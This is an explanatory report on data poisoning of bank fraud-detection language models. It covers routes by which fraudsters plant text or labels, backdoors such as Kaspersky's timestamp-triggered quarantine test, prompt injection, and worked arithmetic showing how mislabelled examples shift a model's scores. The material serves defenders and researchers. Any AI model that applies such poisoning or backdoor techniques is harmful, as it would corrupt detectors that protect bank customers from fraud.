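# Data poisoning of fraud-detection models trained on customer emails, chats and transaction notes

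## What does a language-model fraud tool learn from, and what is data poisoning?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model makes the errors they want. It matters to banks and payment firms because they have begun to train language models on customer emails, chat logs and transaction notes. These models, called fraud tools here, flag suspected fraud, sort it or summarise it for an investigator. Fraudsters write some of the text that the tools learn from. Each training example also has a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", and some of these labels are wrong.

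Bad examples can make the tool less accurate in general. They can also leave a backdoor in it, a learned exception that makes it err when a certain feature is present and behave normally otherwise. Accidental contamination, meaning wrong, misleading or duplicated examples that nobody planted, can do similar damage.

Most of what is known about poisoning language-model fraud tools comes from research on other systems. Researchers have poisoned spam filters, classifiers of security alerts, models of bank transactions and general-purpose language models. No published study appears to have poisoned a language model trained on a bank's own messages, and little has been published about such tools at all. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud and investigation work and found that few dealt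 with fraud at traditional banks and that adversarial testing was usually absent. It is debatable how far results from other systems, such as spam filters, apply to a bank's fraud tool.

### What the tools do

Fraud detection has long relied on fixed rules and on predictive models built from past transactions. Language models add the use of free text. *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI*, on the Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement site, describes possible uses that include scoring a transaction's risk as it happens, ranking alerts by severity and summarising complicated cases. The inputs could include emails and case notes. It is hard to tell how widely language models are used for this work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 57% of surveyed firms had AI for fraud detection at the pilot stage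 or beyond, but that figure covers all types of AI.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat agent for the British bank NatWest that asks customers what happened and classifies their cases as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. In tests on about 3,000 cases, with simulated customers modelled on old phone transcripts, the best version improved classification accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's earlier phone-menu system. *Starling launches AI scam checker for five million* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that customers of Starling, another British bank, can describe a payment in their own words to an assistant, which then asks questions to check for signs of fraud. Payment notes are also free text, and the model described in Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) screens those attached to tiny transfers, though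 for abuse and threats rather than fraud.

NatWest's agent does not learn from its customers. Its developers wrote instructions for outside suppliers' models and did not train any themselves, partly to reduce data risks. A bank that works this way has no training set of its own for a fraudster to poison, although it inherits any problems in the supplier's training data. This arrangement is common. Of the firms surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% build internal workflows on external models, and many also customise some systems in-house.

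Other institutions do train their models. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority ran trials in which one category of task was to sort complex cases into labels such as high, medium or low risk, with extra training where written instructions fell short (*Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, 2025). The trained models could process every case narrative, whereas staff had previously relied on samples, and banks cut the work of preparing suspicious transaction reports by 30 to 80%, according to Rowena (2025) in *Banks Can Slash Production Time by Up to 60% with GenAI*.

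The closest published example of training on scam text itself is a police project described in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026). The project trained small models on Korean National Police data, including about 25,000 scam text messages and 14,000 phone scam conversations. These models beat commercial ones by more than 10% on average, but summarizing long emergency calls remained hard.

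### One case, from chat message to training example

An invented case shows how messages become something a model learns from. Dana, a bank customer, writes in the bank's chat, in her own words, that a man from its security team phoned, had her move £2,400 to a safe account, and now does not pick up. She also typed the payment reference, "flat deposit", but the caller, a fraudster, dictated it. When the bank queries the receiving account, its holder, also a fraudster, emails back that Dana is a new tenant.

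The tool scores the material, and the case goes near the top of the alert queue. An investigator opens it, perhaps starting from a summary the tool drafted, and checks the history of the receiving account. The investigator writes a note that the caller coached the customer, there was no tenancy and the account was nine days old, then closes the case as fraud, which sets the label.

Some weeks later the bank's data team exports the closed cases with their messages, references, notes and labels. It masks names and account numbers and divides the examples into groups. Banks in the Hong Kong trials typically kept 70 to 80% for training, used a smaller share to compare versions of the model during training, and held back about 10% for a final test. Dana's case goes into the training share, the next version of the tool learns from it, and the cycle repeats. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection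 in E-Commerce* (2021) describes such a loop, in which a model selects cases, investigators label them, and the model is retrained on the new labels before selecting the next cases.

Dana's label is a good one because a person looked into the case, but many labels are assigned without an investigation. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators have time for only a limited number of alerts, and that a bank learns about fraud in all other transactions only if customers report it, possibly days later. If Dana had been too embarrassed to write in, the bank could have recorded the payment as legitimate, with "flat deposit" beside it, without anyone having decided that it was.

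Who sets the label also varies between institutions. Police experts labelled the data for Kim and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses online orders from a Chinese payment company. The bank that issued the card set the label for each order, so the company training the model relied on another firm's judgement. The person placing an order can choose much of its text, such as the name, email address and delivery address.

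### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples for one task. The existing model can already process ordinary language, but it has not learned which messages the bank associates with fraud. Fine-tuning teaches it this by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its output for a given input.

Take Dana's message again. The model turns the text into a probability for each label, say 0.30 for "fraud" and 0.70 for "legitimate". The recorded label is "fraud", so the model did badly, and the training program measures how badly with a quantity called the loss:

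loss = −log p(recorded label, given the text)

With natural logarithms, the loss here is about 1.20. It would be zero if the model had given "fraud" a probability of 1. For each weight it is adjusting, the program calculates whether increasing or decreasing it would reduce the loss, then changes it very slightly in that direction. If the model is shown the same message again, it might now give "fraud" a probability of 0.34. The program repeats this process over thousands of examples, usually using each one several times.

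The calculation uses the recorded label whether or not it is true. If the investigator had clicked the wrong button, the same arithmetic would have pushed the weights the other way. The model also uses the same weights for every input, so an update based on Dana's message changes the scores of other messages with similar wording, including messages from people who have never contacted the bank before. Poisoning relies on both facts, which let an attacker who gets suitable examples into the training set influence decisions about text the attacker did not write.

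Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, partly because they worried that models trained directly on experts' written explanations would memorise known patterns and pick up misleading signals. Their models wrote out several pieces of reasoning for each order, each ending in a verdict, and the training program rewarded verdicts that matched the issuing bank's label. Experts don't need to write out their reasoning for this method, but it still depends on the labels, because the program rewards a wrong verdict when the label is wrong.

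### Precision and recall

Two measures of a fraud tool's performance are recall, the share of actual frauds that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually fraud. Improving one often worsens the other, as the tests by Lin and colleagues show.

The test set held 5,000 orders, 480 of them fraudulent. Before training, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, flagged 405 of the fraudulent orders, a recall of 84%. It also flagged nearly 3,600 legitimate orders, so only 10% of its alerts were correct, a measure known as precision. After training, it flagged 204 fraudulent orders and about 450 legitimate ones, which lowered recall to 43% and raised precision to 31%. Whether a bank would want that trade depends on how much a missed fraud costs and how many alerts its staff can review.

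Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure here. A model that never flagged anything would score 90.4% on this test, because 90.4% of the orders are legitimate. The trained model scored 85%. Because fraud is rare, an attacker can remove a good part of a tool's recall while barely changing its accuracy.

### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

Fraudsters can also get past a language model through evasion or prompt injection, which are easy to confuse with data poisoning but don't change the model's weights. In evasion, a fraudster disguises one input, for instance by rewording a scam message until the trained model scores it as harmless. The next message needs its own disguise. In prompt injection, the fraudster hides instructions inside an input, hoping that the model will follow them as if they came from the bank. For example, an email in a case file might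 contain a line meant to make the tool leave something out of its summary.

Data poisoning changes the model itself. The effect appears only after the next round of training, and it persists in every decision the new version makes until someone finds the poisoned examples and repairs or replaces the model.

Prompt injection is the more immediate worry for tools that summarise, because case records legitimately contain text that attackers wrote. Gabani cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models remained vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 0.5 to 8.5% of attempts. In NatWest's tests, input filters recognised prompt injection and hate speech with over 98% accuracy. But such filters are designed to detect manipulative content in a live chat, and a poisoned training example can look like an ordinary message with an ordinary label and contain no instructions.

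In a related attack, retrieval poisoning, someone plants text in documents that the model consults when it answers. The text misleads the model whenever a search retrieves it. Deleting the document ends the problem, whereas deleting a poisoned training example does not undo what the model has already learned from it.

The US standards institute NIST classifies these attacks separately. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists evasion under attacks on predictive systems, which sort or score things, prompt injection under attacks on generative systems, which produce text, and data poisoning under both. A fraud tool that scores messages and also writes summaries is exposed to all three.

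A scam message that evades the tool can also corrupt its training data. If a reworded scam gets past the tool and the victim never reports it, the bank records it as legitimate, and at the next fine-tuning the model learns that this wording is safe. This is poisoning if the fraudster planned it and accidental contamination if the fraudster only wanted the money, but the damage to the model is the same. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) notes the same ambiguity with accounts that fraudsters abandon while searching for a profile that works. These accounts have unreliable labels, and some fraudsters may leave them deliberately to poison the data.

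### Three ways to classify an attack

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that learns from emails already marked as spam or legitimate. They made it useless while controlling 1% of its training messages. They also provide the most useful classification of attacks on such systems, which is based on three questions.

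| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker influence? | The training data ("causative") | Only the inputs to a finished model ("exploratory") |
| Which error does the attacker want? | Bad messages get through ("integrity") | Good messages get blocked ("availability") |
| How wide is the damage? | One kind of message ("targeted") | A broad class of messages ("indiscriminate") |

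Data poisoning is causative by definition, and evasion is exploratory. Poisoning attacks still differ in whether they let bad messages through or block good ones, and in whether they are targeted or indiscriminate. These differences determine what a bank would notice. An attack that lets bad messages through lowers recall, but if it targets one style of fake invoice, for example, recall on everything else may be unaffected and the overall figure may barely change. An attack that blocks good messages lowers precision. If it is indiscriminate, it gives investigators so many false alarms that they stop trusting the tool, which also lets fraud through. A targeted version could delay one business's payments.

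Nelson and colleagues focused on attacks that get legitimate messages blocked. In their example of a targeted attack, a contractor wants a rival's bid to end up in the victim's spam folder. They assumed that the victim always correctly labels the attacker's emails as spam. They noted that an attacker whose emails were labeled legitimate in the training data could do more, including getting spam into the inbox.

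That restriction is reasonable for a spam filter, since most people know spam when they see it. It fits a bank less well, because a fraudster can hold a real account, write polite messages about real payments and collect "legitimate" labels for months. The examples most useful for hiding fraud are then ones that even an honest reviewer would label legitimate.

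## How can a fraudster's text reach the training data, and has it happened?

A fraudster can get text into a bank's training data without access to the bank's computers. Opening an account and writing to the bank can be enough, because the data team may later export those messages along with everyone else's. Getting the text labelled in a way that helps the fraudster is harder. The table lists the main routes.

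| Route | What the attacker controls | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from customers | Text | Taking labels only from investigations and confirmed outcomes; limiting how many examples one customer can contribute |
| Missed fraud that the bank stored as legitimate | Text, and indirectly the label, if nobody reports the fraud | Waiting before treating silence as "legitimate"; investigating a random sample of unflagged cases |
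| Dispute and feedback channels | Text and label, if the bank accepts the customer's answer as the label | Having staff verify the answer before it changes a label |
| Insiders and outside labellers | Label, and sometimes text | Having a second person relabel a sample; logging every change |
| Purchased or shared datasets | Text and label, before the bank receives them | Provenance, the record of where each example came from, who labelled it and when |
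| A model already poisoned when the bank downloads it | Text and label, at the place where someone else trained the model | Choosing suppliers carefully; checking that the file is the one the supplier released; testing before fine-tuning |

Anyone can send a bank a message, but doing so gives an attacker less control than editing a stored label or publishing a model that the bank will download. Few people can do either of those.

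### Who sets the label

The payment reference and email that the fraudsters supplied in Dana's case were labelled "fraud". Correctly labelled text like this improves the tool, because the model learns from it how scammers write. An attacker who wants to hide future fraud needs similar text to be labelled "legitimate".

A customer usually cannot directly choose how their order is labelled in the training data. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, written by staff at Booking.com, names two sources of labels, the company's own investigators and outside notices such as a card issuer's report of fraud. For card payments, the notice is often a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller.

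One gap in this protection is the delay before fraud is confirmed. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of Microsoft's fraud controls for online sales, explains that the final outcomes of recent orders are not yet known, but a system that ignores those orders relies on patterns that are already out of date. A fraudulent order looks legitimate until the chargeback arrives, so a company that trains too early will label it legitimate in the training data.

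Automatic refusals create another gap because a refused order can't lead to a chargeback, so the company gets no outside evidence of whether the refusal was right. If the company then labels refused orders as confirmed fraud and trains on them, the model learns from its own predictions.

An attacker may also not need a wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example carries a label that a reviewer would accept as correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced an attack of this kind. It aims to change a model's decision about one chosen input and works without inside access to the labelling. Customers' inability to set labels therefore makes poisoning harder but does not rule it out.

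Some criminals already maintain accounts that look legitimate, though they do it to borrow money rather than to poison a model. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) describes synthetic identities, fictitious people assembled from the details of several real ones. Criminals use them to act like ordinary customers until they have built a credit record, then take out large loans and disappear. The report cites a survey, commissioned by the company Deduce, in which 87% of firms had extended credit to such customers. The months of normal activity can enter a lender's records as legitimate, so a fraudster who wanted to plant clean-label examples could use the same accounts.

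### How later conduct can change a label

A label often depends on what happens after the message or order, which the attacker can influence. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment based on an online shop that counts an order as legitimate if the customer pays and fraudulent if not. Without touching the shop's database, an attacker can leave an order unpaid and later change its label from "fraud" to "legitimate" by paying or contacting customer support.

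The experimenters generated a small dataset and trained two simple models on it, a linear regression and a support vector machine. They then planted orders in the dataset, adjusting each one mathematically to do as much damage as possible. In some runs they tried to make the model worse in general, and in others to create a backdoor for inputs of their choice.

| | Linear regression | Support vector machine |
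|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 91.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy after 100 planted orders aimed at general damage | 56% | 81.5% |
| Planted orders needed for a backdoor | 21 | 12 |

Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the general attack made the linear regression almost useless. That attack did less damage to the support vector machine, but fewer planted orders were enough to give it a backdoor. A support vector machine can have a more flexible boundary between the two classes, so it can fit a few odd orders with little change to its other decisions, whereas a linear model has to move its whole boundary to fit them.

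Readers can infer little about a bank from these numbers. The article does not include the number of orders in the dataset, so they cannot convert 12 or 21 into a share of the training data. The attack also assumed good knowledge of the model and its data, and the experimenters did not try late payment against a working shop. A real attacker would have to pay for every order whose label they wanted to change, which might be cheap for a dozen orders but expensive for thousands.

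Banks' rules can create a similar weakness if they label a payment according to whether the victim complains. Scammers have a reason to delay the complaint with reassuring messages or a small repayment, because the delay gives them time to move the money. It also keeps the payment labelled "legitimate" for longer, perhaps until after the data team has exported it. If the bank later corrects the case file but not the training copy, the wrong label stays in the training data. Refreshing every label before each round of training would prevent this.

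### False "not spam" reports

The best field evidence comes from webmail, where users label some of the messages. When a user clicks "not spam" to report a filtering mistake, the provider may use that report to adjust the filter. Anyone with an account can therefore supply both a message and its label.

Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This first-hand account from the company under attack shows that criminals have tried to poison a working text classifier for profit.

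The count does not show that the attempts succeeded. Bursztein did not say whether the filter changed, how much extra spam got through, or how many accounts took part. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so skewing one component might have had little effect. The count also excludes any attempt that Google failed to notice.

In an earlier case, an attempt to mislead a spam filter allegedly succeeded. In 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man and several companies over spam sent to Hotmail users. Microsoft claimed that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint alleged that up to 200,000 messages a day were moved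 out of junk folders. An associate of the main defendant then allegedly cited those statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the messages, and Microsoft unblocked them.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, the false reports worked at least partly by deceiving Microsoft's staff, and their effect on the filter is less clear. A bank could make the same mistake if it used customer feedback to decide whether to exempt an account from checks.

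In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) measured the practice using four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The false votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the senders' internet addresses stay in use for longer. This is better evidence of harm than the report about Gmail, although the system harmed was one that pools users' votes, which is much simpler than a language model.

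A bank is less exposed than a webmail provider if an investigator decides each case, but automating the decision makes it more exposed. For example, a bank might text a customer to ask whether a payment was genuine, close the alert if the answer is yes, and store "legitimate" as the label. A fraudster who opened the account or has taken it over can then answer yes and label their own payment as legitimate.

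False feedback can also harm honest people. Bursztein described attackers who report legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. If a bank turned complaints into labels without checking them, false fraud reports could harm a business in the same way.

### Insiders, outside data and downloaded models

Employees and contractors who label cases can change the labels directly, while a customer can only influence them. The U.S. Treasury warns that insiders may find it easier than outsiders to damage an AI system because they more often have direct access to it. An attacker might even get hired for this purpose. *FIFAI II*, a report by Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, on a May 2025 workshop, mentions North Korean operatives who used AI-generated identities to get remote jobs at North American firms and then gained access to internal systems. That example involved stolen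 data, not altered labels, but an attacker could use the same method to join a remote labelling team.

When a bank trains on outside data, it uses examples that it did not see anyone create. FINOS, an open-source industry foundation, warns in its framework for AI in finance that the risk is higher in systems that keep learning from unvalidated or third-party data. Fraudsters' opportunity to use this route was fairly limited in 2024, when the U.S. Treasury found that financial firms shared little fraud data with each other. The Treasury wanted more sharing because small institutions have too few fraud cases of their own to train good models, and American banking associations were already working on it. Pooling data would help those institutions, but it would also let one member's bad examples reach all the others.

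The general language models that banks fine-tune learned mostly from much larger collections of text, which can also be open to tampering. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so the content at an address can change after someone compiles the list and before a developer downloads it. PromptRiskDB, a copy of the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, summarises research on ten popular datasets of this type. Some of the listed websites had expired, and an attacker could have bought enough of them to poison any of the ten datasets. The catalogue classes this work as an exercise because researchers were demonstrating a weakness.

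A bank that downloads a finished model may not know who developed it, because many of the firms that the Treasury interviewed said their suppliers relied on suppliers of their own. The download can also contain malware, which attacks the computer that opens the file. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A virus scan would not find poisoning, because a poisoned model can give wrong answers without harming the computer it runs on.

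### Has anyone poisoned a financial firm's model?

As of December 2026 there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker poisoning a model at a bank or payment firm. Researchers have poisoned models trained on real bank transactions, but only in experiments.

Industry accounts are consistent with that. In 42 interviews held in late 2023 for a U.S. Treasury report, most of the financial institutions said that successful attacks so far had mainly involved manipulating people and faking identities, though they acknowledged that some attackers might have experimented with other methods. At the Canadian workshop, 71% of participants named social engineering among the sector's most acute AI-related security challenges, while 10% named attacks on models. OSFI lists data poisoning as a significant risk but reports no incident. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand,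 2026), published on 4 December, warns businesses of the risk and supports the warning with a laboratory study of language models.

One of the clearest incidents outside finance involves VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. In 2020 researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, someone had used a tool to turn an original file into many altered versions. Some of these could not run but still received the ransomware family's label. Any detector trained on them would have learned from defective examples. Banks could face a similar problem with a shared fraud database if one participant can submit many variations on a single case.

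Published lists of "real-world" poisoning often mix actual incidents with demonstrations. A 2026 monograph from the Israeli research institute INSS includes the attack on web-scale datasets among its prominent real-world cases, although MITRE ATLAS treats it as an exercise. The security company Trend Micro uses the phrase "real-world data poisoning attack" for a case study of how an intruder could tamper with a model stored in the cloud.

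Other accounts are fiction written for training or marketing. Nexus SecOps offers an exercise about a regional bank with $42 billion in assets and a criminal group responsible for $180 million in fraud. The bank, the group and the losses are all invented, though the details are precise enough to pass for a news story. *AI-Powered Payment Manipulation*, from the digital-asset custody company Liminal, describes a fictional payment firm whose fraud model is poisoned.

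Specific claims with no apparent source are the hardest to deal with. The web article *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning* states that in March 2024 Microsoft discovered 340,000 poisoned records in a fraud-detection system, which had let through $12 million in fraudulent transactions. The story appears to have no statement from Microsoft or other primary source behind it, so it should not count as an incident. The same article also states that IBM found poisoning affects 23% of working machine-learning systems each year, but Vectra AI found no figure for how often poisoning occurs in any survey it checked.

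The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A bank might never recognise an attack, and it has little reason to publicise one it does find. A planted "legitimate" label can look exactly like one that resulted from an investigator's mistake or a victim's failure to report a scam, and without provenance records the bank may be unable to tell which it was.

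## How does poisoned text make a detector less accurate?

A detector learns which text goes with which label, so planted examples can change how much a word or phrase counts for or against a message. SpamBayes, the spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, only counts words, so a reader can work out the change by hand.

### A filter that counts words

SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score between 0 and 1. A word that appears only in good email scores 0, and one that appears only in spam scores 1:

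P(w) = s / (s + g), where s = N_S(w) / N_S and g = N_H(w) / N_H

N_S is the number of spam emails in the training data, and N_S(w) is the number of those that contain the word w, so s is the share of spam that contains w. N_H, N_H(w) and g are the same figures for good emails.

Suppose the training data holds 5,000 good and 5,000 spam emails, and a small supplier's name appears in 10 good emails and 1 spam email. The name's spam score is 1/11, or 0.09, so it makes an email look less like spam. An attacker then sends 101 spam emails containing the name, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. The training data now holds 5,101 spam emails, 102 of which contain the name, and the name's score rises to 0.91.

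| Word | Good emails with it | Spam with it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10 | 1, then 102 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Common | 500 | 50, then 151 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Both words start with the same score because they appear ten times as often in good email as in spam. The rare word's score flips because the word appears in only ten good emails, compared with the attacker's 101. The common word's score barely moves because 500 good emails contain it. Ordinary business email is full of rare words, such as surnames and product names, so an attacker has many to choose from.

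SpamBayes relies less on a word's raw score when it has seen the word in only a few training emails. It averages the raw score with a neutral starting value, which counts for more when fewer emails contain the word. But the attack emails increase the number containing the supplier's name from 11 to 112, so the filter gives the name's new, wrong score more weight than it gave the old one.

SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from neutral. By default, it labels the message spam if the result is above 0.9, good if it is 0.15 or below, and "unsure" otherwise. If an attack raises the scores of enough everyday words, SpamBayes starts to label good emails "unsure" or spam.

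### The dictionary and focused attacks

Nelson and colleagues tested this with a public collection of emails, many of them from the energy company Enron. Their training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. In the dictionary attack, each planted email contained a list of words. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

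The attack using the Usenet word list made the filter misclassify 36% of good messages with 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set. The experimenters judged that most people would gain nothing from using the filter after that. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary list because it included slang and common misspellings. The filter still caught spam about as well as before. Every planted email was spam and was labeled as spam, so a reviewer checking labels would have found no errors.

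The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged. When attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the whole original training set. A bank chat window or payment reference field with a length limit would not accept messages that long.

The focused attack needs much less text because it targets one email that the attacker expects. The experimenters picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and planted 300 attack emails containing guesses at the target's words in a 5,000-message inbox. When they guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Many invoices and payment requests follow a template, which makes their words easier to guess.

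These results changed the debate about whether poisoning mattered in practice. Two years earlier, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) had reviewed the published tests and called such attacks "either impractical or defeatable". In one of those tests, adding common English words to spam had cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67%. Graham-Cumming also tried an attack with the opposite aim, getting more spam through. The attack needed 341,700 extra spam messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter.

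An attacker can therefore cause false alarms with relatively few correctly labelled spam emails, but would need a very large number of them to hide spam. Hiding spam takes relatively few emails only if they are labelled "good". The formula is symmetrical, so if a word found in 10 spam emails and 1 good one scores 0.91, 101 planted emails labelled good would lower its score to 0.09.

### A model that learns from another system's verdicts

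DeepQuarantine, a neural network built by the security company Kaspersky, holds back suspicious emails while Kaspersky's main anti-spam system updates its rules. It reads only technical headers, such as the message's identifying code and the name of the mail program. Its training label for each email is the main system's verdict.

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how Kaspersky staff poisoned DeepQuarantine. To simulate an attacker who wanted a rival company's emails quarantined, they added headers resembling the rival's, labelled "spam", to the training data. In a real attack, obvious spam in the body would lead the main system to label the emails "spam", and DeepQuarantine would process only the headers.

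Once the planted headers made up more than 5% of the data, the model showed a strong tendency to quarantine the rival's real emails. Precision and recall hardly changed. One likely reason is that the testers had put the same share of planted headers, also labelled "spam", into the test data. This is realistic, since companies often draw training and test data from the same stream, but it meant that the model scored higher for learning what the attacker wanted.

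Five percent of a training set of 100 million emails is 5 million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. When the planted headers also carried a timestamp matching the new model's release date, 0.1% was enough to make the model flag the rival's emails that day. Comparing the old and new models' scores on legitimate email exposed both attacks, but not a version with a timestamp a year in the future, which had no visible effect in any test before release.

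A bank would have a similar weakness if it used an older rule engine to label messages for a new language model. The rule engine might flag a payment because of the device or the account's history. If the language model is trained only on the message, it will associate the label with whatever wording the message contains.

### How wrong labels move a language model

A language model interprets the word "deposit" using the text around it rather than giving it a fixed score, so "deposit for the flat" and "move your deposit to a safe account" can have opposite effects on the fraud score. A dictionary attack would probably work poorly, because the model could learn that long lists of unrelated words are spam without changing how it scores normal sentences. An attacker would do better to change the label the model associates with a whole type of message.

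The decision boundary separates the texts that a model classes as fraud from those it classes as legitimate, and every training example pushes on it. With the loss used in fine-tuning, the push from one example on the model's score is proportional to

y − p

where p is the model's current probability of fraud, and y is 1 if the recorded label is "fraud" and 0 if it is "legitimate". Suppose the model gives a familiar type of scam message a probability of 0.9. A correctly labelled example pushes the score up by 0.1 units, and a wrongly labelled one pushes it down by 0.9. One wrong label therefore cancels nine right ones at that point.

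As p, the model's estimated probability of fraud, falls, each correctly labelled scam raises it more strongly and each mislabelled one lowers it less. If the model cannot tell the messages apart, these effects balance when p equals the share of them labelled "fraud". With 20% wrong labels, p settles at 0.8, so a tool that flags anything above 0.5 still catches these scams. Scattered labelling mistakes can therefore do little harm to the tool's decisions.

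Mistakes concentrated in one type of message, by contrast, can stop the tool from catching that type of fraud. Suppose a bank has 1,000 fraud cases in its training data, of which 20 involve fake flat deposits. If 21 similar messages enter the data as "legitimate", only 20 of the 41 deposit messages are labelled "fraud", and p falls to 0.49. The tool stops flagging deposit scams, while the other 980 fraud cases are unaffected. This is the rare-word effect applied to a type of message. In practice the boundary would probably move less, because deposit scams share wording with other scams, whose correct labels would partly offset the false ones.

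### Experiments with wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and systematic labelling errors. They fine-tuned a language model to sort messages, for example by choosing the department that should handle a support request, and changed some of the 2,818 training labels. Random errors replaced a label with any wrong one, while systematic errors always used the label most easily confused with the original. They also trained a classifier based on counts of words and character sequences on the same labels.

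| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy of language model | Accuracy of word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 20%, systematic | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% |

The language model lost less accuracy from errors than the word counter did, but systematic errors lowered its accuracy more than twice as much as random ones at the same rate. Khan and Misri estimated that the full training set with 20% systematic errors was only as useful as about 455 correctly labelled messages. Each result for the language model trained with errors comes from a single run, and another language model wrote all the messages and labels, so the exact figures may not apply to real customers' messages.

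Wrong labels also made the model less confident. With 20% random label errors, its average confidence was 12 points below its actual accuracy, whereas models trained on clean labels were overconfident. A bank that reviews only cases above a fixed score could miss frauds that the model still ranks near the top.

Accuracy can fall sharply as the share of wrong labels approaches half. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained three older language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.7 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it by between 9 and 37 points. Typing errors in 40% of the training texts lowered accuracy by less than half a point, which is reassuring for banks, since customers often misspell words.

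An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip fewer of them. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) found that flipping a well-chosen 5% of labels could reduce a model's accuracy or make its training unstable. The attack used the model's gradients, which are the directions in which each training example pushes the model's weights. A customer writing to a bank would not normally have that information.

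### Why correct examples can lose their pull

The balance can also shift during training. As the model learns the correctly labelled examples, their y − p shrinks towards zero, while y − p for the wrongly labelled ones stays far from zero, so they still affect the model strongly. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) proves that, in a simple linear model, correctly labelled examples dominate training at first, but their influence fades and the model eventually memorises the wrong labels.

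Language models that have already learned from large amounts of text seem to resist wrong labels for longer. Tänzer and colleagues, in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), found that BERT, an early language model, mostly ignored wrong labels for a long phase of training. Models can also memorise errors without repeating them on new cases. In the arithmetic experiments of *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models memorised planted wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

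However, this early protection is not universal. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which models learned the wrong labels before the right ones when every training step used the whole dataset. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained models to find names in text, and their result is more worrying for banks. The models first learned the correct pattern when the errors were simulated, but began fitting real labelling errors immediately. Real errors tend to follow patterns, which a model can learn as easily as correct ones.

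Fraud labels have a particularly strong pattern, because banks store undetected frauds as legitimate but rarely make the opposite mistake. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) expresses this as

probability of a recorded fraud = (1 − η) × probability of an actual fraud

where η is the share of frauds that nobody records. If 70% of messages with a certain wording are fraudulent and η is 40%, a model trained on the records will learn a probability of 0.42. It would miss these messages at a threshold of 0.5 even without an attack.

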